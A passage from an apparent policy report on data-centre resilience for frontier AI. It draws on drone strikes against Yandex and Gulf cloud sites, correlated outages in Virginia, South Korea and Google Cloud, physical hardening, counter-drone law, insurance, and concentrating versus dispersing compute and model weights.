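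The disruption to services grew as more sites went offline. After the first strike, Yandex said its main consumer services were running normally and advised cloud customers to switch to its other zones, but some websites went down, including those of Russian Railways and the property portal Cian. By the third strike, the remaining capacity was not enough. More than 80 services failed or were disrupted, according to Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*, including the voice assistant Alice and the interface other companies use to access Yandex's language model. Banking app users and retail chain customers also reported problems.

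Yandex put its cloud into emergency mode and restricted some functions to keep the core running. On 23 October it opened a new site and announced that it had recovered 90.47% of customers' data, as Vedomosti reported in *«Яндекс» почти полностью восстановил доступ к данным клиентов Yandex Cloud* (2026). The main services returned only towards the end of the month. On 10 November the company said it had recovered 97.16% and gave up on the rest, because the equipment was too badly damaged and the affected customers had no backups on its platform. Customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing, according to Interfax's *"Яндекс" восстановил доступ к 97% клиентских данных в Yandex Cloud*.

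These are the company's own figures, and they are clearer evidence for backups than for distance, because Interfax does not report where Yandex kept the copies that survived. Yandex's later decisions suggest that it values both. It now turns on backups by default for new virtual machines and is spreading its computing across new, independent sites in several Russian regions.

In mid-October, days after the Vladimir strike, drones also hit a data centre of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, in the Saratov region. UA.News reports in *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia* that a senior manager told Politico the attack had not affected the bank's operations. Martin describes the site as still under construction, so this would be unsurprising.

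### Visible, fixed, slow to rebuild and dependent on power

The strikes leave little doubt that a state at war can find ordinary data centres, and frontier campuses are easier to find. Concealment has not been cleanly tested. Journalists found that Yandex had blurred four of its sites on its own map service, but The Insider noted in *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* that nobody knew when or why. The blurring failed if it came before the strikes, but if it came afterwards it is not evidence of whether concealment works. Yandex has not disclosed the location of its newest zone. That might work for a site of a few dozen megawatts in a large country, but a developer cannot hide a gigawatt site.

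The computers in a data centre can be moved even though the building cannot. Yandex's three supercomputers for training AI models were at Sasovo, which had two, and Vladimir, which had one. In mid-October Martin expected the strikes to set back Russian AI because sanctions would make it hard for Yandex to replace the machines' Nvidia chips. Later that month Yandex announced that all three were undamaged and that it had already moved them elsewhere, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс»: суперкомпьютеры компании не получили повреждений при атаках на ЦОДы*. There is no independent confirmation.

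Yandex's supercomputers ranked only between 101st and 161st in the world in June 2026, according to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026). A company can move a few racks by lorry and set them up in any hall with spare power and cooling. A campus that draws as much electricity as a city has no such hall to move to, so the premise holds almost without qualification at frontier scale.

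The best-supported premise is that rebuilding is slow. More than six months after the strikes, Amazon was still replacing equipment in the UAE. Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy researcher, told Politico that two of the Yandex sites were still offline and that their equipment would be hard to replace because Russia imports most of it and faces both sanctions and high world demand. A frontier developer in the United States would face the same high demand, though not the sanctions.

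Yandex restored its main services in about three weeks only because it did not wait for repairs to the damaged buildings. It moved data to a new site and arranged for rival cloud companies to take some of its customers, according to IBC World News' *Ukraine Strikes Yandex Data Centre in Russia*. Amazon's customers also recovered by moving to other existing data centres.

Power was a weak point in almost every case. At Sasovo the cloud zone first reported a power-supply problem. The strikes around Vladimir also damaged the local electricity network and cut power to parts of the city, though crews had restored about 80% of it by that Sunday morning. Amazon's summary of the damage lists structure, power and water but not cooling, and Yandex has published no breakdown. The engineering argument that an attacker can stop a campus through its cooling plant is sound, but these strikes do not demonstrate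 it.

### Copies bring back data, not chips

None of these attacks destroyed a frontier training cluster. Amazon's Gulf sites ran general cloud services, and the Kaluga site was designed for about a sixteenth of the power of the New Carlisle campus. Martin expects the Yandex strikes to have almost no effect on the global AI competition. No leading developer has yet lost its main campus, so arguments about the effects of such a loss are extrapolations from much smaller losses.

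The extrapolation is more reliable for weights than for computing. Weights take up only terabytes, and a developer with one encrypted copy offline in another country would have fared as well in the Bahrain strikes as the customers with backups did, without needing a second working campus. Such a copy is also much less useful to a thief than a hall full of chips with the weights in memory. A developer can therefore protect the model itself from a strike cheaply and with little added risk of theft.

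Restoring a backup also requires spare computing capacity. Customers who restored theirs in Europe or Asia used machines that Amazon already had there, but in Russia spare machines are running out. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026) cites industry estimates that customers already occupy nearly 90% of the country's cloud capacity and that Moscow has only about 50 megawatts of unused data centre space. President Putin has ordered private operators to set aside a tenth of their capacity, which the state can claim at 24 hours' notice.

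Moscow's whole reserve is about a twentieth the size of New Carlisle. A developer that lost a campus as large as New Carlisle would need around a gigawatt of suitable chips that were idle or doing work it could interrupt, and that were close enough together to train one model. Small sites near users cannot fill the gap, as Mint acknowledges in its account of Martin's argument. With only copies of its best model, the developer could still serve some customers, but its next training run would have to wait for chips.

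### Whether a state can simply strike every site

Critics of dispersal reply that it offers little protection against a determined state, which will strike five sites as readily as one. The October attacks are good evidence for this. Besides Yandex and Sberbank, drones hit facilities linked to the internet company VK and the Federal Tax Service, and the targets were in six Russian regions. The Russian Defence Ministry claimed to have shot down 479 drones on the night of the Vladimir strike, but the site still went offline.

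By the earlier arithmetic, if four sites each had a 3% chance of failure in a year and failed independently, three or more would fail in the same year about once in 9,500 years. In this campaign, Yandex had damage at three sites within four days. When an enemy is attacking, nearly all the risk of losing every site comes from a shared cause.

That reply is weaker than it seems, because the states in these wars struck many sites within their reach while sites beyond it kept running. All six Russian regions are in the European part of the country. Amazon advised its customers to move to Europe, the United States or the Asia-Pacific, which Iran's drones did not reach. Russian companies are now looking for space in Kazakhstan and Belarus. Yevgeny Svidersky, an executive at the cloud company ITGlobal.com, said they want a backup site that does not share the main site's network and energy supply.

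Yandex also had time between the strikes, a day after the first and two more after the second. That was too little to move a data centre but enough to warn customers and shift some of the load. An enemy who can eventually hit every site may still need several nights to do it, so the defender has a chance to respond between strikes that it would not have with a single campus.

Distance may not protect a frontier developer in the United States or China, however, because the most capable states have missiles that can reach any point on land. Against such an enemy, five campuses at opposite ends of a country are protected mainly by the scale of the attack needed to destroy them all, and by whatever would make a government hesitate to launch it. A single fortified site would be no safer unless the money saved by guarding only one place bought air defence that could stop the attack, since a state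 that can hit five sites can also hit one.

What a campus is used for may also affect whether an enemy strikes it. Kubo Mačák, a specialist in the law of war, told Politico that a data centre counts as a military target only if it makes an effective contribution to military operations and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Storing military intelligence or running military AI tools could meet that test. A developer that puts defence work on the same campus as its public services may therefore expose both to attack, at least by an enemy that respects the law. Joseph Jarnacki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, thought the Yandex strikes probably broke the law of war.

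### The Stargate UAE campus

The Gulf strikes have already disrupted plans for Stargate UAE, an AI campus that Iran has threatened by name. The campus was originally planned for a ten-square-mile site, and OpenAI was to take a fifth of its planned 5 gigawatts. More than a year after the announcement in May 2025, nobody had signed a lease, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

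In September Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the UAE was revising the plan. According to Arab48, the options include dispersing the buildings over several sites and hardening them by putting some underground and making them more resistant to blast. The government has not published a decision. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centres and their undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed. The cost of insuring such property in the Gulf has risen.

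Dividing the compute among several sites would limit the damage from any one hit, but sites spread around the Emirates would all remain within Iran's range. Iran put two of Amazon's three UAE zones out of action in the same attack. The sites would also be large and hard to hide. If the government divided the 5 gigawatts among five campuses, each would be about as large as New Carlisle, the biggest campus in operation today.

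## When separate sites fail together

Two sites fail independently if knowing that one has failed does not change the odds that the other has too. In the earlier figures, each site has a 3% yearly risk of failure, and a tenth of that risk comes from a shared cause. In a year when the first site fails, the second then has about a 12% chance of failing.

Sites can be independent for one kind of failure but not another. Two campuses in neighbouring towns will not burn in the same fire, but one storm can flood both. An owner therefore has to check each cause of failure separately, and recent accidents show which causes people tend to overlook.

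### A failed power line in Virginia

On the morning of 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure put a 230-kilovolt power line in Northern Virginia out of service. The line's protection correctly isolated the fault, but data centres in the area still disconnected from the grid and switched to backup power, which removed about 3,800 megawatts of demand without warning. That is more than three times the IT power of the New Carlisle campus. It was the largest such event on record for PJM, the company that runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states.

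The data centres disconnected in two waves. About 2,970 megawatts of demand dropped off when the line failed. That loss raised the voltage on the network, which caused other data centres, drawing another 1,099 megawatts, to disconnect. (These figures are preliminary and add up to slightly more than the total.) Grid operators cut generation to match the lower demand and restored the balance within nine minutes.

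A smaller event on 10 July 2024 shows why so many data centres react alike. Data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts disconnected from the grid. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, investigated the event in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. A device that protects a power line against lightning failed and caused a lasting fault. Automatic switches at both ends of the line kept trying to reconnect it, and the voltage nearby dipped six times in 82 seconds, each time for less than a tenth of a second.

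Many data centres had a control that counted such dips. Typically, three within a minute moved the building to backup power, where it stayed until someone reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. At that moment, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid without any utility equipment disconnecting it, and it stayed off for hours.

The servers probably kept running. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services writing in a personal capacity, describes such a transfer in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* as a clean success from inside the building. But the events are still evidence of a shared weakness. While the sites ran on their own generators, they had all lost the same layer of protection, and a regional diesel shortage could have stopped many of them at once.

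Savalia blames companies' reuse of the same reference designs from one campus to the next, which makes their equipment disconnect under the same conditions. Two distant sites with the same settings would still fail at the same moment only if something disturbed both. The voltage dips in Virginia were local, so a campus such as New Carlisle, about 800 km away but also on PJM's system, would share only the wider effects, such as a change in the grid's frequency or, at worst, a blackout across many states.

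On 1 August 2026, Texas brought in rules that require large electricity users to stay connected through brief disturbances. The federal energy regulator has ordered NERC to file its first enforceable standards for data centres by the end of 2026, but PJM does not expect the minimum requirements for staying connected through voltage dips until 2027.

### How clustered AI data centres are

A single line could affect so much computing because many data centres stand close together. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026) shows that the roughly 1,300 large data centres operating in the country in 2024 clustered in places such as Northern Virginia, Dallas–Fort Worth and Phoenix. It also estimates a jump in new power plants about three years after a county gets its first data centre, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.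 If the delay is real, a new campus relies for its first years on a grid that other users already share.

*Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) tries to forecast where the clustering will lead up to 2030, covering Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle and Apple. The researchers collected company reports, government documents and news articles from 2015 to 2025 and had the language model GPT-4o-mini predict the regions where each firm would expand. Regions that the documents discussed optimistically scored higher. The model also estimated the number of chips at each site, their power draw and their hours of use, and the researchers used these estimates to calculate electricity demand.

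They then divided each region's data centre demand in 2030 by its expected electricity supply, which they extrapolated from growth between 2019 and 2024. They call this ratio the Power Stress Index. Above 0.25, a region may need new transmission lines or extra supply at peak times, and above 0.40, demand is extremely concentrated.

| Region | Data centre demand as a share of supply, 2030 |
|---|---|
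| Ireland | Close to 0.5 |
| Oregon | Above 0.25 |
| Virginia, Nebraska, Washington | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Texas, Japan, Australia | Below 0.10 |

Fewer than ten regions account for nearly two thirds of the six firms' projected demand. North America, Western Europe and the Asia-Pacific together hold more than 90% of the projected computing capacity.

The ranking is less reliable than it looks. The researchers checked only their global total against an outside forecast, from the International Energy Agency. That forecast implies about 265 terawatt-hours for the six firms, within the study's range of 239 to 295, but the total could be right even if demand is assigned to the wrong places. Because the tone score runs from −1 to +1, the published formula could give a region with unfavorable coverage a negative probability, and the paper does not explain what happens then. For existing sites, the researchers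 divide demand equally among campuses, whatever their size. They also count only Virginia's own generation as its supply, although the state can import power through PJM. One co-author works at Meta, one of the six firms.

The index is best read as a rough guide to where many owners will depend on the same strained system. It does not measure the chance that sites fail together, since a region could have a low ratio and still have all its campuses beside one substation.

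In a regulatory filing, Virginia's local utility, Dominion, counted 172 warnings in 2026 that ordinary corrective measures might not be enough after a further fault. That was up from eight in 2023, according to The Vanguard USA's *Dominion puts Virginia grid utilization at 41% in filing*. The warnings were concentrated in Loudoun and Prince William counties, where the data centres are. Dominion cautions that a warning does not necessarily mean equipment is overloaded in normal conditions.

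### Three government data centres in South Korea

South Korea's government ran some 1,600 computer systems from data centres in three cities, Daejeon, Gwangju and Daegu. On 26 September 2025 a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a server room in Daejeon. According to the national AI strategy committee's plan, *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (국가인공지능전략위원회, 2026), the fire burned out that room, but all 709 systems in the building stopped, and the last took 95 days to return. Crews had to repair the cooling and clean dust from equipment before restarting the undamaged rooms.

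The government's centres were dispersed, but each ran different systems, and the committee found that no system ran live at two centres at once. So Gwangju and Daegu kept working but could not take over for Daejeon.

Copies of the data were not much better placed. Only 54 of the 709 systems had a disaster recovery system, meaning equipment elsewhere that could take over or restore them, according to 김's (2026) report on a state audit, *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*. Of 690 backups, 237 were in the same server room as the original. The G-Drive, a storage service for officials' files, had no backup at all, and the government judged its 858 terabytes unrecoverable, as Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire* reported. A ministry source attributed the missing backup to the volume of data, according to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts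 647 government services*. Volume would not prevent the backup of a model whose weights fill a few drives.

The audit also traced the cause to unregistered firms that dismantled battery racks without fully cutting the power, according to Financial News' *BAI* (2026). The agency had been moving batteries out of the server rooms to reduce the risk of fire after a 2022 blaze at a private data centre, and its contractors had illegally passed the work to these firms. The agency had set no recovery times or priorities, and 12 of the 58 most urgent systems took more than three weeks to return. An analysis for the auditors put the total damage at about 351 billion won, nearly six times the agency's lower estimate.

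Five months before the fire, the national fire agency planned to inspect the building. An official refused because the server rooms were a security zone, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). An inspection might not have prevented the fire, which started during later work. Still, a developer that secures a campus against spies will have the same reason to keep inspectors out, so it should arrange for inspectors it can vet.

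By mid-2027 the government wants 121 Daejeon systems copied live to Gongju, a neighbouring city, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*. It will also run its 76 most important systems at two separate centres. For two centres to hold identical data at every moment, each change must reach the second centre before the first treats it as saved, so saving takes longer the farther apart they are. Interior ministry officials told the committee that recovery time approaches zero if the second centre is within 50 km. A copy in Gongju would have survived the fire, but the cities are close enough that an earthquake or a regional blackout could affect both.

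AI developers can largely avoid this trade-off when protecting weights from loss. A finished model does not change, so a copy on another continent never goes out of date. Weights change constantly during training, but a developer that saves them every few hours and sends each version far away would lose only a few hours' work if the training site failed.

### A software error in every Google Cloud region

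Distance doesn't protect sites against a mistake that spreads over the network. On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud had failures in all its regions within seconds. According to Google's incident report, the fault was in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's limits. Each region runs its own copy of the program.

Two weeks earlier, Google had added code to Service Control for a new kind of limit. The code could not handle missing values, and it had no switch for turning it on one region at a time. The flaw had no effect at first because no policy used the feature. Then a policy with blank fields entered the database, which replicated it worldwide within seconds. In every region, Service Control read the blank fields and crashed, then restarted and crashed again.

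Engineers found the cause within about ten minutes and had turned off the faulty code roughly half an hour later. Some of the largest regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because so many copies of the program restarted at once that they overloaded the database they depended on. Google lost no equipment, and the outage was short compared with those in Daejeon or the Gulf. But extra regions would not have helped, since each would have received the same data and run the same code.

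Staggering the change across sites would have helped. If an owner sends each change to one site and waits before sending it to the next, a bad change stops one site instead of all of them. The main drawback is slower updates, and urgent security fixes cannot always wait. Google also promised to redesign the program so that requests go through when a check fails. That suits a public cloud service, but a developer guarding model weights would want a failed check to block access, even if that caused an outage.

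### Checking whether two sites are separate

These cases suggest a list of dependencies to check before counting two sites as separate. The table applies this list to two pairs of campuses. The first pair is in Loudoun County, Virginia, and neighbouring Prince William County, on the same grid. The second is the Loudoun campus and one in Abilene, Texas, about 2,100 km away on a different grid. The campuses are hypothetical, so where the answer depends on the owner's choices, the table lists what to find out.

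| Shared dependency | Loudoun and Prince William | Loudoun and Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Shared: one line fault can disturb both | Separate grids with only limited links between them |
| Power equipment and its settings | If both use the same design, one dip can move both to backup | A shared design is a weakness, but a line fault in one state does not reach the other |
| Fuel | Probably the same diesel suppliers; check gas pipelines | Separate diesel suppliers; check where gas for each site comes from |
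| Fibre routes | Cables may share a trench or an exchange building | Separate locally; check whether long-distance routes meet |
| Control software and passwords | Shared unless the owner separates them | Shared unless the owner separates them |
| Storms, floods and earthquakes | Largely shared | Separate |
| Contractors and maintenance staff | Probably shared | Check for national contractors |
| Data and spare machines | Check that each site has a copy and could take over | Check the same |

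The two Virginia campuses would protect a developer against a fire at one of them, but the developer should count them as one site when planning for a grid disturbance or a major storm. A second power line into each campus would help with local faults but leave both on Dominion's network. On-site turbines would help more, provided they did not all burn gas from the same pipeline.

The Texas pair is much less likely to fail together from physical causes. *Load at Play* (Nieboer, 2026) notes that on the day Virginia's data centres dropped off the grid, the Texas grid served a preliminary record of 91.1 gigawatts without price spikes. One day proves little, and Savalia cites NERC's finding that sudden disconnections by large users in Texas have become more frequent since 2023. But a developer can treat the two grids' failures as close to independent, apart from rare events such as a national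 fuel shortage.

Shared control software is the dependency most likely to cancel the benefit of separate sites. If one administrator's account can shut down both campuses, or one update reaches both on the same night, the Texas pair is no safer from a software failure than the Virginia pair. To make it safer, the developer would need to give each campus its own accounts and control systems and update them on different days.

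A developer should count its sites separately for each cause of failure and judge its protection against total loss mainly by the causes with the lowest counts. Suppose it has five campuses, three in Northern Virginia and two in Texas, all under one control system. It should count five sites for a building fire, two for a grid failure and one for a bad update to the control system. Adding a sixth campus under the same control system would not change the last count.

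## What walls, guards and air defence can protect at a single campus

A developer that keeps everything at one campus has no backup site, so it has to harden that campus. It must keep out intruders and eavesdroppers to protect the weights, and withstand physical attack to protect the computing. These jobs need different defences, since a metal-lined room that stops radio signals from leaking won't protect the transformers from a drone, and a concrete roof won't stop someone from using an administrator's stolen password.

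A site can protect model weights from theft and still fail to keep its computers running. If an explosion cuts the power to a campus and the guards keep everyone out, the weights are safe, but the developer loses all its computing until engineers repair the supply. To judge a site, an owner has to decide what attack it should withstand without losing the weights and, separately, what attack it should withstand without losing computing.

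### Design basis threats

The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* defines a nuclear plant's "design basis threat" as the most severe attack that its security force must be able to repel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, sets one such threat for sabotage that could release radiation and another for the theft of nuclear material.

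The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) describes attackers who may come in several groups through several entrances, have help from insiders, use bombs in vehicles or boats, attack computers, and be willing to die. The NRC keeps their number and exact weapons secret. To choose the number, its staff analysed the size of the groups behind hundreds of terrorist attacks. Some members of the public wanted at least 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on 11 September 2001. The NRC refused because it does not plan for the worst case, since people can always imagine a larger attack.

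Data centres have no design basis threat that covers both theft and strikes. RAND's security levels come close for theft, since each specifies the attacker's people, time and money. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* recommends layered protection, formal risk assessments and giving security staff a say before the owner buys land, but it doesn't specify an attack to defend against. For strikes, a developer might write its own. It could assume an attack by fifty drones in one night and fifty more three nights later, and require three quarters of the chips to be running within a week of the second attack.

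The nuclear rules would be a poor template for keeping a campus running under attack. Their sabotage standard aims to prevent a release of radiation, so a reactor that shuts down safely when attacked has met it. An AI campus that shuts down safely has protected its weights but lost the computing that the enemy wanted to stop.

Owners also have a reason to want the government to set a milder threat or looser rules. In June the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed replacing many detailed security rules with performance goals, while keeping design basis threats. The NRC estimates that the changes, which also cover drug testing and paperwork, would save the industry and the agency $45 million to $52 million a year. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping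 Proposed Changes* (2026) that the proposal would weaken protection to save reactor owners money. AI developers would have the same incentive if a government set a threat that their campuses had to defend against.

### Perimeters and guards

The best-guarded nuclear sites put one secure area inside another. The *LANL Engineering Standards Manual* (2026), from the US weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, requires stricter controls as people move inwards from areas open to the public. The innermost areas hold the most dangerous quantities of nuclear material, and no vehicle may enter them. A perimeter of barriers, cleared ground, lights and sensors surrounds them to detect intruders and slow them down until guards arrive. Staff watch the alarms from two separate stations, so that one attack cannot stop the site from calling for help.

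Walls and guards work against people on foot, vehicle bombs and employees carrying things out. Signs at Los Alamos warn that guards may use deadly force, which the Atomic Energy Act authorises. Private guards at a data centre are not covered by such a statute and work under ordinary state law.

Guards are cheap compared with what they protect. A post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time guards once leave and training are included. Forty posts would need about 200 guards, who would cost $30 million a year at an assumed $150,000 each. In May, Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment firm BlackRock, put the investment in a one-gigawatt data centre at $50 billion to $75 billion, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The guards would cost about 0.06% of the lower figure each year.

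### Reinforced buildings, power and cooling

A thick roof or an underground hall can protect chips from blast, fragments and fire, but not the whole campus. The cooling equipment still has to be outdoors and the transformers are usually above ground, so a strike on either would stop an underground campus just as it would one above ground.

An underground hall would still shorten the outage. The owner would have to replace cooling towers and transformers, which may take months, but would keep the chips, the most expensive part. Brookings calls reinforced and underground construction costly but gives no figure, so its work isn't enough to judge whether the saving justifies the cost.

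Power and cooling are easier to protect by dividing them than by covering them. A campus with eight separate blocks, each with its own transformers, generators and chillers, loses an eighth of its capacity when a drone hits one. Walls between the blocks can stop a fire from spreading. The Security Industry Association recommends backup power and several independent utility feeds. It also tells owners to plan to switch to other sites almost immediately, which is impossible with a single campus.

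The NRC considered a cheaper kind of shield, the "beamhenge", a frame of steel beams and cables that would stand some distance from a reactor and break up an airliner. About 820 comments on its 2007 rule asked for this or other barriers against airborne attack. The NRC rejected such barriers because it thought measures to limit the damage were enough. Its studies of a few plants had found that an airliner was unlikely to damage the core and release radiation. At an AI campus, a frame with finer mesh might set off a small drone before it reached a transformer, but the frame would have to let air flow around the cooling equipment.

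### Who may stop a drone

American law limits what a campus can do about a drone overhead. According to Facilities Dive, the federal government treats drones as aircraft, so interfering with one has been illegal for almost everyone. Jamming one may also break communications law.

Congress has widened the exceptions. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) describes who may now act against drones. The Justice and Homeland Security departments have had limited powers since 2018, and the SAFER SKIES Act of December 2025 extended similar powers to state and local police officers whom the FBI has trained and certified. Those who disable drones must take a two-week residential course. The FBI may certify officers and employees of these forces but not contractors, so a developer's private guards cannot qualify.

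Police could protect a campus from drones all year, because a critical site can get a standing plan that lasts up to 365 days. Officers may act only against a credible threat and in proportion to it, and they must tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within five minutes of switching on a system that can disable drones. The shortage of trained officers is a bigger constraint than these rules. By 1 July 2026 the FBI's centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies. Not counting federal agents, that is enough to staff about twelve posts around the clock nationwide, at five people per post.

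Owners are allowed to watch for drones with radar, cameras and microphones. It is unclear whether they may also use radio receivers, which pick up the signals between a drone and its pilot. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw and Roberti (2026) argue in *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice* that the July rule leaves owners unsure whether using these receivers breaks wiretap law. The FAA has proposed letting owners of fixed sites apply for limits on drone flights, provided they can receive the identification signal that drones broadcast. An attacker is unlikely to broadcast one, but a flight limit would at least make any drone over the campus suspicious.

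A Senate bill would give private owners of critical infrastructure their own authority to use counter-drone technology against credible threats. The main argument against it is the risk of accidents. Jamming can disrupt the radar, communications and satellite navigation of passing aircraft, according to DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026). In November five federal departments agreed on a joint process for testing such equipment with the FAA. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said trials on the southern border had shown that lasers could work safely alongside civil aviation, though his own department ran the trials.

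Jamming cuts a drone's link to its pilot or to navigation satellites, so it does little against a drone that steers by its own camera. Defenders need lasers, nets, guns or interceptors to stop those drones.

### Air defence against many cheap drones

A campus depends on the armed forces for defence against missiles, aircraft and large military drones. The NRC concluded in 2007 that shooting down aircraft takes military weapons and is more than anyone can reasonably ask of private guards. It also warned that a commercial operator would need time to identify a hostile aircraft and get permission to fire, and that a defensive missile might hit the surrounding community. The NRC was considering airliners, but the same problems apply to a drone that crosses the fence a minute after radar detects it.

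Even a good defence lets some drones through if an enemy sends enough. If the defence stops each drone with the same probability, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through rises with the number of drones in the same way that the chance of theft rises with the number of sites.

| Drones sent | Defence stops 90% | Defence stops 95% | Defence stops 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
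| 10 | 65% | 40% | 10% |
| 50 | 99% | 92% | 39% |
| 200 | Almost certain | Almost certain | 87% |

An enemy can spread the drones over several nights. If it sends ten a night for ten nights, there is a 63% chance that at least one hits, even if the defence has a 99% chance of stopping each drone. The odds are worse if the defender runs out of interceptors before the enemy runs out of drones.

The damage depends on the campus's layout. If 200 drones attack a defence that stops 95% of them, about ten get through. Those ten would probably shut down a campus with one substation. On a campus with eight blocks, each with its own power and cooling, ten random hits would damage about six blocks and leave about a quarter of the capacity. Dividing the power and cooling helps a good deal against a few drones but much less against a sustained raid.

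Interceptors and trained crews are also in short supply. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the United States has used between half and two thirds of its missile interceptors since June 2025 (Defense Daily, *NNSA, Task Force Sign Agreement To Share Counter-Drone Data*). A campus would compete with military bases and cities for the rest. The head of the Pentagon's counter-drone task force says that demand for counter-drone systems already exceeds supply, and expects the American market to reach $30 billion a year by 2030 (Defense Daily, *DoD Counter-Drone Task Force Director Sees $30 Billion Annual Market By 2030*).

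### Fixed costs favour one campus

Much of this protection costs about the same for a large site as for a small one. A campus needs two alarm stations, a counter-drone crew and an air defence unit whether it draws 200 megawatts or a gigawatt, so five small campuses need five times as many of each. The economic case for concentration is that one campus can afford protection that five could not.

Some costs rise more slowly than the number of sites. A square campus of 4 square kilometres needs 8 km of fence. Dividing the same land among five square campuses would take about 18 km, a little over twice as much. A very large campus can lose part of the advantage of concentration. Stargate UAE's original ten square miles would form a square about 5 km on each side, which one short-range air defence unit might not cover.

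Money matters less than this argument suggests, because a company that can afford the chips can also afford good guards and fences at five sites. On the earlier assumptions, forty guard posts at each of five campuses would cost $150 million a year, or 0.3% of the price of one $50 billion campus. The NRC's proposal would save all American nuclear plants combined about a thousandth of that price.

The case for concentration is much stronger for resources that money cannot quickly buy, such as interceptors, certified officers and vetted staff. A government with one air defence unit to spare could protect a single campus, but if it had five campuses, four would be undefended. Training more officers and building more interceptors would weaken this argument, but neither will happen within a year.

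### A bigger prize draws a stronger attack

The objection to concentration is that an enemy will put more effort into a more valuable target. The earlier arithmetic held the attacker's effort fixed. Suppose instead that the attacker spends whatever pays best. It attacks a site that is worth V to it, the developer has put d into defence, and the chance of success follows the same ratio rule, a / (a + d). The attacker's best choice of a is then √(Vd) − d, provided V is greater than d, and

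chance of success = 1 − √(d / V)

If d is at least as large as V, an attack costs more than it is worth and the attacker stays away.

If a single campus is worth 100 units to an enemy that wants to destroy it, and is defended by 49 units, an attack has a 30% chance of success. If the developer divides both the chips and the defence equally among five campuses, each is worth 20 units and has 9.8 units of defence. The chance of success at each is still 30%, so the average loss is the same, but the chance of losing everything falls from 30% to 0.2% if the outcomes are independent. Concentrating the defence does not protect the developer any better against strikes, because the enemy concentrates its attack to match.

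Fixed costs restore some of the single campus's advantage. If each site after the first uses up 2 of the 49 units, five campuses have 8.2 units each and the chance of a successful attack on each rises to 36%. The developer then loses more on average than with one campus but is still far less likely to lose everything. The comparison favours dispersal more strongly if destroying the only campus is worth more to the attacker than destroying five parts of it one by one, for example because it would knock a country out of a race. If destroying the single campus is worth 150 units, the chance of success against it is 43%.

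Theft is different because a copy of the weights is worth the same wherever it is stolen. If all five campuses hold the model, each is worth 100 units to a thief but has only 9.8 units of protection. A thief who targets one has a 69% chance of success, compared with 30% at the single campus. So the objection is a good argument against concentrating the chips, but not against keeping the weights at one campus.

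These percentages depend on made-up values, and governments don't make decisions by such exact calculations. But the basic point holds because an attacker could gain so much. RAND's strongest class of attacker spends up to $1 billion on an operation, a fiftieth of the cost of a $50 billion campus.

### What war did to insurance in the Gulf

Advocates of a single fortified campus say that insurance can offset some of the loss of a building. Ordinary commercial policies exclude armed conflict, so owners have to buy separate war cover, which the Gulf strikes made scarce. *The cost of 'war insurance' in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026) reported in April, citing Joe Peiser, an executive at the insurance broker Aon, that the annual price of a $100 million policy had risen from $250,000 to $5 million, or from 0.25% to 5% of the sum insured. *Middle East firms rush for war cover* (Business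 Insurance, 2026) reported that S&P Global Ratings put the price of war cover for Gulf real estate at 6% to 8% of a property's value, up from well below 1%.

A 5% premium covers insurers' expected losses, their profit and the risk that one campaign hits several insured buildings at once. It therefore does not mean that they expected to lose one building in twenty each year.

The limit on cover matters more than the price. Before the war, a data centre developer could insure a single property for up to $3 billion. By April, Peiser thought his firm could probably arrange at most $100 million, or 0.2% of the value of a $50 billion campus. Even the old limit would have covered only 6%, so the owner of a campus that size in the Gulf would have borne nearly all the risk of war before the fighting began.

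## How each added site creates more ways to steal model weights

Theft is the best argument for concentrating compute, and advocates can cite RAND's Security Level 2 (SL2), which includes gathering all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems. A developer cannot record or restrict access to weights on a machine it has forgotten about. SL2 therefore requires the developer to keep weights on servers and off laptops, and either to block stray copies or to search its network for them regularly.

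The advice is about the number of systems, not the number of campuses. A developer could follow it with well-run servers at five campuses, or break it at a single campus by letting researchers copy files freely. The number of campuses starts to matter with the physical security that RAND adds at higher levels, because every campus that holds the weights needs all of it. At SL3, staff guard or lock the data centre at all times and sweep it for intruders and planted devices. At SL4, they also log all access meticulously and keep other devices away from the machines that store weights. At SL5, nobody enters without supervision.

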